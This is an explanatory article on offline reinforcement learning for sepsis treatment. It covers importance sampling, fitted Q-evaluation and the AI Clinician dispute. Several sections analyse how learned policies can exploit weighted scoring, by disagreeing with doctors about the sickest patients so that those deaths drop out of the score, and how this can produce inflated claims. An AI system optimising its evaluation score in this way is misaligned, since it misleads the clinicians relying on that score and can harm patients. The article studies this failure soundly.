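# Offline reinforcement learning without online testing: hidden errors and uncertain evaluation in treatment recommendation

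## How a treatment policy is learned and scored from past records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision affects the situation in which the next is made. The program usually learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting its rule for choosing actions. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn this rule from a fixed set of past records, without trying any actions itself.

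Researchers use offline reinforcement learning in medicine because hospitals hold large stores of records and nobody wants an untrained program to experiment on patients. But the results are hard to check without trying them on patients, since a research team with a new treatment policy usually has only more records of the old treatment to test it on. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviewed this literature and found many policies learned from past data but little evidence from actual use.

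### One patient as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is an infection that has begun to impair the organs. In intensive care, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Zhao notes that sepsis has become a recurring test case for offline reinforcement learning because treating it involves a sequence of decisions, its outcomes are serious, and large collections of records exist. The AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, was learned from such records.

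*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses a setup common to many sepsis studies. Its data cover 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care records, with 47 measurements and personal characteristics for each patient. The study divides every stay into four-hour intervals.

One such patient might be a woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure is falling. Her *state* is the summary of her condition that the program receives for each four-hour interval, including her blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and age. The *action* is what her doctors give her in that interval. Gottesman and colleagues sorted fluids into five levels (none, and four quartiles of the doses that doctors gave) and did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. In the next interval she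 is in a new state and her doctors decide again. The *reward* is a number that expresses how good the result is. Here it is zero until the end of the recorded stay, when it becomes positive if she survives and negative if she dies. Her *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards up to that point.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The probability that policy π chooses action a in state s is usually written π(a | s). The doctors' own habits also form a policy, the *behaviour policy*, written b(a | s) below. Doctors did not record this policy, so researchers have to estimate it from what the doctors did.

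The total reward along a trajectory is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, except when γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. The *value* of a policy, V(π), is the average return that patients would have if that policy chose their treatment. Q(s, a) is the average return for patients who start in state s, receive action a, and receive whatever the policy recommends from then on. Much of offline reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q and recommending the action with the highest estimate in each state.

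Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish online from offline learning by where the data come from. An online algorithm repeatedly collects new data with its latest policy and uses them to update that policy. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed dataset collected by some other policy. They add that clinicians would hesitate to treat patients with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question.

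### Why trying an action corrects a wrong estimate

Suppose 500 patients in a certain state received a moderate dose of vasopressor and 300 of them survived (60%). Two other patients in the same state received a very high dose, and both survived. Averaging the outcomes gives the high dose an estimated survival rate of 100%. But even if its true survival rate were also 60%, there would be a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both patients survived.

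An online learner would correct the 100% survival estimate by acting on it. If it gave the high dose to the next ten patients, about four would die, and the estimate would drop to about 67% (8 out of 12), then approach the true rate of 60% as more patients were treated. An offline learner can't test the dose on new patients, so it keeps the 100% estimate and recommends the dose to everyone in that state.

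Choosing the dose with the highest estimated survival rate makes the problem worse because it favors overestimates. Suppose ten rare doses each have two patients on record and a true survival rate of 60%. The chance that both patients survived on at least one of these doses is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%. A well-documented dose with the same true rate will have an estimate close to 60%, so it will almost never rank first. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls wrong value estimates for poorly documented actions "extrapolation error", and criticizes algorithms that choose actions by estimated value without considering how accurate the estimate is.

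The error also spreads to earlier states. Many algorithms compute the value of today's action from the estimated value of the best action in tomorrow's state, which is called bootstrapping. If the action that looks best tomorrow was overestimated by chance, every earlier state that leads there gets an inflated value too. Levine and colleagues point out that acting in the environment would normally correct this overestimation, but that offline the errors accumulate with each round of training.

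*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) separated the effect of missing feedback from that of a lack of data in an experiment on Atari video games. It trained two identical neural networks on the same data in the same order, but only one of them, the active network, chose the moves that generated the data. The active network learned to play well from this data, while the passive one generally failed. Across 57 games, the two networks rated different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on. In a harsher version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained one, and its performance still decayed quickly in all but the easiest games.

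The usual explanation only partly accounts for the failure in these experiments. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on its partner's bootstrapped values, the overestimation vanished but most of the failure remained. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the main cause is flexible networks extrapolating wrongly where data are sparse. The experiments used games, however, and simpler linear models did much better. The researchers could see the failure only because they occasionally let the passive network play, and a hospital has no equivalent way to test a treatment policy.

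In the sepsis data, the policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records held almost no untreated patients that ill, so the algorithm ranked an option doctors rarely or never chose above treatments with known bad results.

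Conservative Q-learning and simulators are partial remedies. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the recorded practice. They also note that the penalty can keep the policy close to mediocre treatment when such treatment dominates the records. A simulator can supply the missing feedback. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed data and then tests them on simulated patients, so the results depend on how well the simulator's developers modeled physiology. To evaluate policies for real patients, researchers still rely mostly on past records.

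### Scoring a policy by reweighting past patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from data that another policy produced. The recorded outcomes followed the doctors' decisions, and the new policy, here called the *evaluated policy*, would have recommended different treatments, so averaging those outcomes does not estimate its value.

Importance sampling deals with this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the evaluated policy would have chosen. The calculation has four steps.

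1. Estimate the behaviour policy. With a limited number of distinct states this is a matter of counting: if 40 of 200 patients in a state received a certain dose, b for that dose is 0.2.
2. For each decision in a patient's trajectory, divide the probability of the recorded action under the evaluated policy by its probability under the behaviour policy.
3. Multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight: wᵢ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …
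4. Multiply each patient's return by the weight and average over all n patients: V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ.

Suppose four patients each had two treatment decisions, the return is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and the evaluated policy always recommends one definite action. Anna's doctors followed the policy both times, in states where doctors do so with probability 0.5 and 0.25. Her weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8, so she counts as eight patients. Ben's doctors also followed it both times, in states where the probabilities are 0.5 and 1, so his weight is 2. The other two patients each received at least one treatment to which the policy gives probability zero, so their weights are zero. If Anna lived and Ben died, the estimated average return is (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5, even though no policy can achieve more than +1.

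If the behaviour probabilities are correct and the assumptions discussed below hold, the estimate is right on average at any sample size, and such absurdities average out with enough patients, though that can mean a very large number. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues obtained unweighted estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude, on a scale from −100 to +100.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of patients:

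V(π) ≈ Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For Anna and Ben this gives 6/10 = 0.6, which is a possible value because the estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns. But the estimate is biased in small samples, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

This is why a score needs an *effective sample size* beside it, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted data. The usual formula is

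effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, that is 10²/(8² + 2²) = 100/68, or about 1.5 patients out of four. Some researchers use the term more loosely for the number of patients with a weight above zero, which is two here. This count is never smaller than the formula's result, so it can make the evaluation look more reliable than it is.

Even the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which is a generous count of the usable data, can be small. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 of them kept a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals against 13 in the whole data. The most favourable case the researchers could construct, a fixed rule that always takes the doctors' most common action, left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

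A common fix is to soften the policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard recipe, in which the recommended action gets a probability of, say, 0.99 and the other actions share the remaining 0.01. Every trajectory in the cohort then has a non-zero weight. With 25 actions, however, one disagreement between the policy and the doctor still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, if doctors chose both actions equally often. Softening the policy this slightly may therefore barely change the formula's result.

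### What happens over a long stay

The problem grows with the number of decisions because the ratios multiply. A three-day stay has 18 four-hour intervals. If doctors choose the recommended action with probability 0.5 in each interval, independently of the others, the chance that they do so all 18 times is 0.5¹⁸, or one in 262,144. A database of 17,000 patients would contain fewer than 0.1 full matches on average, and most likely none. If it did contain one, that patient would have a weight of 262,144, and the score would depend on that patient alone.

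| Probability of the recommended action at each step | Share of 18-step stays that match throughout | Expected matches among 17,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 28 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 306 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 2,552 |

Over long stays, importance sampling can accurately score only policies that differ little from existing practice. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) drew that conclusion and advised using such data to refine what doctors already do, with less hope of discovering new treatments. This is a problem for anyone who wants a large improvement, which generally requires departing far from existing practice.

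Per-decision importance sampling leaves later ratios out of the weight on an early reward, because later actions cannot affect that reward. This helps in diabetes, where every glucose reading can carry a reward, but not in the sepsis problem, where the only reward comes at the end and needs the full product of ratios. Other methods avoid the product by estimating how often each policy visits each state and reweighting single steps, but they assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, without such an assumption, even the lowest attainable uncertainty can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

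### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation

Fitted Q-evaluation relies on that assumption about the state. It estimates Q for the evaluated policy by working backwards through the records, without using weights or needing a patient whose whole stay matches the policy.

The procedure starts with Q at zero everywhere. For each recorded step, in which a patient in state s received action a, obtained reward r and moved to state s′, it computes a target:

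target = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

It then fits a regression model, often a neural network, that predicts the target from s and a. The fitted model becomes the new Q, and the procedure repeats. After the first pass Q reflects only the reward of the current interval. After the second it reaches one interval further ahead, and after 18 passes it covers three days. Finally the procedure averages the value of the recommended actions over the patients' first states:

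V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | first state of patient i) Q(first state of patient i, a)

In effect, the method joins one patient's first day to another patient's second day where the two passed through similar states, so it does not need full matches.

The regression target can be unreliable because it includes Q(s′, a′), the value of the action the evaluated policy would take next. If doctors rarely took that action, the regression has to extrapolate. Fitted Q-iteration, a common way of *learning* a policy, uses the same procedure, except that its target takes the highest Q in the next state instead of the average under a given policy. If a dose looked excellent during learning because two patients who received it happened to survive, it will look excellent again when evaluated on the same patients.

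Tang and Wiens compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis patients, where they could compute each policy's true value. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated stays, scored each one on another 10,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies best, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the truth (1 would be a perfect ranking). Weighted importance sampling reached 0.74, although its scores for good policies scattered over almost the whole possible range. These results support using fitted Q-evaluation to rank candidates, but the main test was an easy one because the simulated doctors chose treatments at random. Every action was therefore common in every state, and no hidden reasons influenced the choices.

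Doubly robust estimation combines a model with weights. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the form for a single decision:

V(π) ≈ V̂(s) + ρ [r − R̂(s, a)]

V̂(s) is the model's prediction of the policy's value, R̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient received, and ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that treatment. The bracket is the model's error on a real patient, which the formula weights by ρ and adds to V̂(s). For longer stays, the formula applies a similar correction at every step. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right.

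If both are somewhat wrong, the combination offers no such guarantee. In the simulator, its weighted version had a rank correlation of only 0.64, lower than either of the methods it combines. On the real sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that a doubly robust estimate seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors, but this possible advantage disappeared under a weighted estimator with no model. They traced the advantage to their model, which estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, when a value of 50 would already have meant that nobody died.

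### What has to be true for a score to mean anything

All these formulas use records of one policy to evaluate another, and they rely on mostly the same assumptions. Only some of these assumptions can be tested with the data.

*Overlap* means that doctors at least sometimes took each action that the evaluated policy could take in the same state. Where π(a | s) is above zero, b(a | s) must be above zero too. Researchers can check this assumption against the records better than the others, by counting. The count is never fully conclusive, because a state made of dozens of measurements rarely occurs twice, and researchers must first decide which patients are similar enough to group. When overlap fails, the importance sampling estimate shows no sign of the problem, because the sum contains no patients who received the missing actions. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the values of those actions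 by extrapolation. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) makes the uncertainty explicit by proposing upper and lower bounds on the policy's value, under the assumption that outcomes change smoothly between similar cases.

The assumption of *no hidden confounder* is that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome at any decision in the stay. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls this sequential ignorability and shows that the importance sampling formula gives the true value when the assumption holds.

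Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded states, but at the bedside 50 look gravely ill and 50 look fairly well, a difference nobody records. Whichever dose they get, 40% of the gravely ill and 80% of the others survive. Doctors give the high dose to 40 of the gravely ill and 10 of the others. Among the 50 patients given the high dose, 16 + 8 = 24 survive, or 48%. Among the 50 given the low dose, 4 + 32 = 36 survive, or 72%. If every patient got the low dose, 60% would survive. Weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both estimate 72%, which is 12 points too high, because they treat the low-dose patients as typical of all 100. Zhao notes that agreement between estimators is a diagnostic, and that the assumptions they share must still be examined.

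No statistical test on the 100 records could reveal the fault, because they have no column for the variable that matters. Gottesman and colleagues say that statistics alone cannot verify that the data include every confounder. Clinicians who know what people at the bedside look at have to make that judgement.

The records must also show the right actions at the right times. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) distinguishes the treatment a patient received from the one in the chart. Late charting, coding mistakes and orders that nobody carried out can make the two differ, and the error rate may depend on how ill the patient is. Both the weights and Q refer to the treatment actually given, so using the charted one instead generally biases the score. The paper shows that the patient's next state can help recover the true treatment, since a drug affects that state. The correction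 needs assumptions, for instance that a charting error is unrelated to the outcome, given the patient's state and true treatment. Hospitals can partly check this assumption if they have a second source, such as an infusion pump's log. The treatment table alone can reveal impossible entries, but not a wrong dose or time that is plausible.

An *adequate state* contains everything from the past that bears on the next decision and its result. Researchers can partly test whether a state is adequate by checking whether adding earlier measurements improves predictions. They can also change how the state summarizes the past and see whether the recommended treatments change. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements, learned a policy, and then repeated the process, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new policies chose the same treatment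 as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. At most one of several conflicting recommendations for a patient can be the best, and the researchers could not tell from the data which, if any, was.

### Why held-out records repeat the fault

Careful studies split the records at random, often 80% for learning and 20% for testing, so that they don't score a policy on the patients it was learned from. If the two patients given the high dose survived by chance, the outcomes of test patients given the same dose may reveal this. But with two such patients in the learning set, the expected number in the test set is only half a patient, so often there will be none.

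A random split does not protect against the other faults, however large the database. If the patients from the bedside example, or a million like them, are split at random, both parts will show about 72% survival for the low dose and 48% for the high. If a ward's software records vasopressors an hour late, it does so for both the learning patients and the test patients. A policy that has learned the error scores well because the test data contain the same error. Tang and Wiens state that their procedure requires both parts to follow the same distribution, with the same patient physiology and the same behaviour by doctors. This condition makes the comparison fair, but it also ensures that any systematic flaw is present in both parts.

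Records from a later year or another hospital make a harder test, and Zhao recommends them because random splits conceal changes in practice and differences between institutions. They can expose a fault specific to one hospital, such as the late software, but are less useful for finding faults that hospitals share. For example, doctors everywhere treat patients who look worse more aggressively, whether or not anyone records how those patients look. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, approach this problem by asking what a given kind of data can determine at all. If observational records cannot determine a policy's value, more of them will not help, and researchers need either further assumptions or an experiment.

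## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the high score of giving no drugs

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that their AI Clinician chose more valuable doses of fluids and vasopressors than the doctors in the records did. A few months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the 2018 paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim.

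### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Komorowski and colleagues used MIMIC-III records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's record, from around the time sepsis began, and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results, age and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, as in Gottesman's study. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

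For each state and action, the researchers then counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, were discharged or died. They divided these counts by their total to get transition probabilities, which formed a simple model of how patients respond to treatment. To keep the policy close to real practice, they excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

An algorithm called policy iteration used this model to find the best action in every state. It starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates the value of each state under it. It then switches each state to the action with the highest calculated value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy is optimal for the model, but it is good for patients only to the extent that the model correctly predicts what each treatment does.

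### The reported advantage over clinicians

Komorowski and colleagues learned 500 policies, each from a random 80% of the patients, and scored each policy on the other 20% with weighted importance sampling. They softened the policies so that the recommended action had a probability of 99%. They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the same patients and recalculates the score for each sample. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

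They then scored this policy on a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States. eRI has no data on 90-day survival, so here the reward depended on whether the patient died in hospital. The median score was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time under the policy, instead of 17%.

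With the discount factor of 0.99, we can estimate the death rates these scores imply. A patient who survives after 18 steps, the full length of a record, contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. In eRI, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, so full-length records would give the clinicians a score of (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, close to the reported 56.9. On the same scale, a score of 84.5 would mean that no patients died. If the patients given weight in the estimate had shorter records of 14 steps, the same score would mean that about 2% of them died.

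A fall in mortality from 16% to 2% or less is hard to believe, especially since Komorowski and colleagues write that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had uniformly failed for 10 to 15 years. More likely, the weights favoured patients who survived. The lower quartile of the bootstrap estimates, 84.3, is exactly the return of one survivor with a full-length trajectory, as we would expect if a few survivors had nearly all the weight in many of the samples.

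The advantage also depended on how the researchers estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy. They kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the behaviour policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower limit for the AI policy was above the upper limit for the clinicians in only 66.4% of these runs.

### How giving no drugs can beat the clinicians

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues also scored a random policy and a "zero-drug" policy, which gives no fluids or vasopressors, on the MIMIC-III test patients. Jeter and colleagues noticed from the published chart that the zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 runs. Few doctors would believe that patients with sepsis do better without either treatment, so Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or in the scoring.

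A small example shows how the scoring can produce this result. Suppose 100 patients each need one treatment decision. Sixty are mildly ill and 40 are severely ill. Doctors give drugs to 20 of the mildly ill patients and all of the severely ill ones.

| Patients | Number | Survived | Weight of each patient under the no-drug policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, no drugs | 40 | 38 | 1.5 |
| Mildly ill, drugs | 20 | 19 | 0 |
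| Severely ill, drugs | 40 | 24 | 0 |

1. The doctors' score includes everyone. Of the 100 patients, 81 survived and 19 died, so the average return is 81 − 19 = 62.
2. The no-drug policy agrees with the doctors only for the 40 untreated patients. Doctors withhold drugs from two thirds of the mildly ill, so each of these patients gets a weight of 1/(2/3) = 1.5.
3. All the other patients received drugs, which the policy never gives, so their weights are zero. All 16 deaths among the severely ill drop out of the calculation.
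4. The weighted score is 1.5 × (38 − 2) × 100 / (40 × 1.5) = 90.

The no-drug policy therefore scores 28 points higher than the doctors. But if only 4 of the 40 severely ill patients survived without drugs, and the mildly ill did as well as before, its true value would be 61 − 39 = 22. Softening the policy so that it gives no drugs with 99% probability does not help, because the severely ill patients together would still get only about 0.03% of the total weight.

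Weighting works for the mildly ill because the 40 untreated patients can represent all 60. It fails for the severely ill because doctors treated all of them, so the data include no untreated patients to represent that group. Importance sampling does not reveal this lack of overlap.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, explain the problem in general terms. A treatment policy can't change who arrives at the hospital, so the weights should average 1 within every group of arriving patients. In the example, they average 1 for the mildly ill but 0 for the severely ill. An algorithm that searches for the highest weighted score can exploit this by recommending, for patients whose recorded outcomes were bad, actions their doctors didn't take.

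Scoring the policies on separate patients does not reliably prevent this. Liu and colleagues cite the AI Clinician as a study that relied on such a split. If a policy avoids the doctors' usual treatment for a group that does badly, that group drops out of the score in the second set of patients too. The eRI test could remove the luck in picking the best of 500 policies, but it used the same weighting.

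Liu and colleagues measured the effect in a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, where they knew each policy's true value. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy learned online scores 100, the policies they optimized for the weighted score had an average true value of 77. Estimates from separate validation patients were about 16 points too high, though this error varied widely over five runs. When they allowed only treatments that similar patients in the records had received, the average true value rose to 96 and the average error fell to about 1 point.

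On the real sepsis records, the same restriction raised the effective sample size from 289 to 437, which is still only 15% of the 2,995 test patients.

Researchers still use weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. The weights also remain a difficulty. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from clinicians' estimated practice.

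### The reproduction and the untreated patient

Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 but did not yet have it when they did their analysis, so they built their own version from the published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, to be sure that everyone had needed treatment. They also shortened the time steps from four hours to one, partly because blood pressure can fall and recover within four hours.

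These patients were much sicker than the original group, and 40% of them died, which corresponds to a score of about 20. The best policy in the reproduction scored about 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality. By this measure, the policy was clearly better than the doctors.

Jeter and colleagues then plotted their policy's recommendations for one patient. For much of the time between about hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, the level under which guidelines recommend treatment. For hours, the policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors.

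They suggested that the AI Clinician had learned to avoid treating very sick patients so that it would not be penalised for their deaths. This explanation does not fit how Komorowski and colleagues trained it. Policy iteration used the transition model and no importance weights, so the policy could not have learned to exploit the weights. The researchers used the weights afterwards to choose one policy out of 500, and that choice could favour a policy that happened to disagree with the doctors about patients who died.

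### The authors' reply

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the reproduction used a different model and less than a third as many patients. It also included only patients who received both drugs, which left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. These are good reasons not to treat the reproduction as a test of the AI Clinician.

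They also questioned the example. The patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while raising the vasopressor dose little or not at all, which is unusual and suggests a reason that the plot does not include. Trials had also found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, which was one reason they had rewarded long-term survival instead of normal pressure. The plot shows that a policy can score well and still make recommendations that a doctor would want explained, but it does not prove that this recommendation was wrong and is not direct evidence about the original policy.

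Komorowski and colleagues agreed with much of the criticism about the zero-drug policy. They wrote that weighted importance sampling discards the patients who received drugs when it evaluates this policy, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the AI policy's score had the same problem. They argued that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led the AI policy to recommend no drugs most of the time, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They added that the clinicians' policy had the lowest score of the three, although it is closer to giving no drugs than the AI policy is.

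Neither argument rules out the problem. In the example above, a policy that gives the mildly ill no drugs and the severely ill twice the highest dose any doctor used would also score 90. It gives a large amount of drugs, but the severely ill again have a weight of zero, so it scores the same as the no-drug policy. Disagreement with the doctors removes patients from the score, whether the policy gives more drugs or less. The clinicians' low score is also expected, because their policy matches the treatments they gave and all of the deaths count.

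A better defence is that the AI Clinician could choose only among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues found that doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This makes a complete lack of overlap at a single step less likely, but 5% is low when doctors and the policy must agree over several steps. At that rate, only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended treatment at two independent steps in a row, so most small groups of severely ill patients will contain no such patient.

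The count also leaves 237 states in which doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time or less. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with the original code and looked at such states in *Trajectory Inspection*. In the 100 states where doctors followed the recommendation least often, they did so 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. These states accounted for 26% of transitions in the training data. In 99 of them, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but in 87 the policy recommended one, often at a high dose.

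One of the patients Ji and colleagues examined had just had heart bypass surgery and was recovering well. Her state, in which most measurements were normal, appeared 632 times in the training data. The most common treatment was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor; of the patients who received it, 148 survived and 13 died. Only six patients had received the treatment the policy recommended, 848 ml of fluid with a vasopressor, and all six survived.

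The policy chose a treatment with a 100% survival rate in six patients over one with a 92% rate in 161. If the true rate were 92% for both treatments, there would still be a 60% chance that all six survived. The recommendation could have harmed this patient. Her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, and Ji and colleagues note that more fluid would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

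These findings support the reply's claim that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but they contradict its claim that the system avoids suggesting treatments doctors almost never gave.

As a second piece of evidence, which did not use importance weights, the 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This comparison has a similar weakness, because patients who need little treatment have less room to differ from the recommendation than very sick patients on large, changing doses. The reply also concedes that the original chart averaged the differences over the stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

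Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in their 2018 paper, and in their reply they described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Jeter and colleagues were therefore warning about harm from a deployment that the developers had not proposed. But the 2018 paper did claim that the AI Clinician's treatments were reliably more valuable than the doctors'. In Imperial College London's news release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton went further and wrote that the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy". The retrospective scores were too weak to support either claim.

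### What the simulation check tested

Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition model fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42.

This close match mainly reflects the treatments that doctors usually gave. The AI policy's value depends on treatments they gave less often, and errors in the model's predictions for those hardly affect the simulation. In the bypass patient's state, doctors chose the recommended treatment 6 times out of 632. If the model overestimated survival after that treatment by 50 percentage points, its average estimate for the state would be only about half a point too high under the clinicians' policy, but 50 points too high under the AI policy,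 which always gives that treatment.

Even for the clinicians' policy, matching these two averages is a weak test. Suppose 100 patients spend their whole stay in a single state. Fifty stay for one step and all survive, while the other 50 stay for nine steps and 20 of them die. The records then contain 500 steps, so in a model built by counting, a stay ends at each step with probability 100/500 = 0.2 and ends in death with probability 20/500 = 0.04. Simulated patients stay 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average, and 0.04/0.2 = 20% of them die. Both numbers match the records. But the model gives a patient who has already stayed eight steps a 20% risk of death, when the true risk is 40%.

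The same arithmetic works with 750 states. If simulated patients start in the first states recorded for real patients, a model built by counting transitions will reproduce the average mortality and length of stay in those records, even if the states leave out important parts of a patient's history. Small changes, such as leaving out rare transitions, only make the match less exact. If Komorowski and colleagues compared the simulation with the records that supplied the counts, they would have found close agreement even with a poor model.

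Ji and colleagues compared the whole distribution of stay lengths and did find a poor fit. In the training data, the lengths formed a rough bell shape, with many stays cut off at the 20-step limit. The simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily less common. This was partly because the original code attached the patient's 90-day outcome to the last available step of a cut-off stay, as if the patient had left intensive care then. In the resulting model, even critically ill patients might therefore be discharged within hours.

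The errors became larger when Ji and colleagues simulated the AI policy. Among simulated patients who were discharged and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors at their last step, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharging them from intensive care, so many of the simulated recoveries were clinically implausible.

In *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), another simulator built from MIMIC-III, choosing treatments at random gives a similar average return to following the clinicians' estimated policy. Its developers attribute this to the small number of poor decisions in the records. A model can therefore correctly predict mortality under current practice while barely distinguishing a good treatment choice from a random one.

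### Why some learned policies undertreat the sickest patients

In a May 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues had already described policies that withheld treatment from patients who seemed to need it, as Jeter and colleagues later did. These policies tended to undertreat the sickest patients because the records contained almost no untreated patients that ill. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote the paper, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper.

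That mistake arose during learning, and importance sampling makes it hard to detect. The policy disagrees with the doctors about the patients most likely to die, so those patients get little or no weight in its score.

An earlier sepsis model had also performed poorly for this group. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), patients with moderate organ failure had low mortality when their doses matched the model's recommendations, but matching doses were not associated with the best outcomes in the most severe cases. The paper suggests a lack of data as one reason and advises against relying on the policy for these patients.

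With a different reward and a different description of the patient, offline learning may recommend too much treatment for the sickest patients instead of too little. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) used one-hour steps, nine actions and additional rewards tied to organ function. Their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors gave them about 40% of the time and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers did not conclude that the doctors were wrong, because the training data did not include families' decisions to stop intensive treatment.

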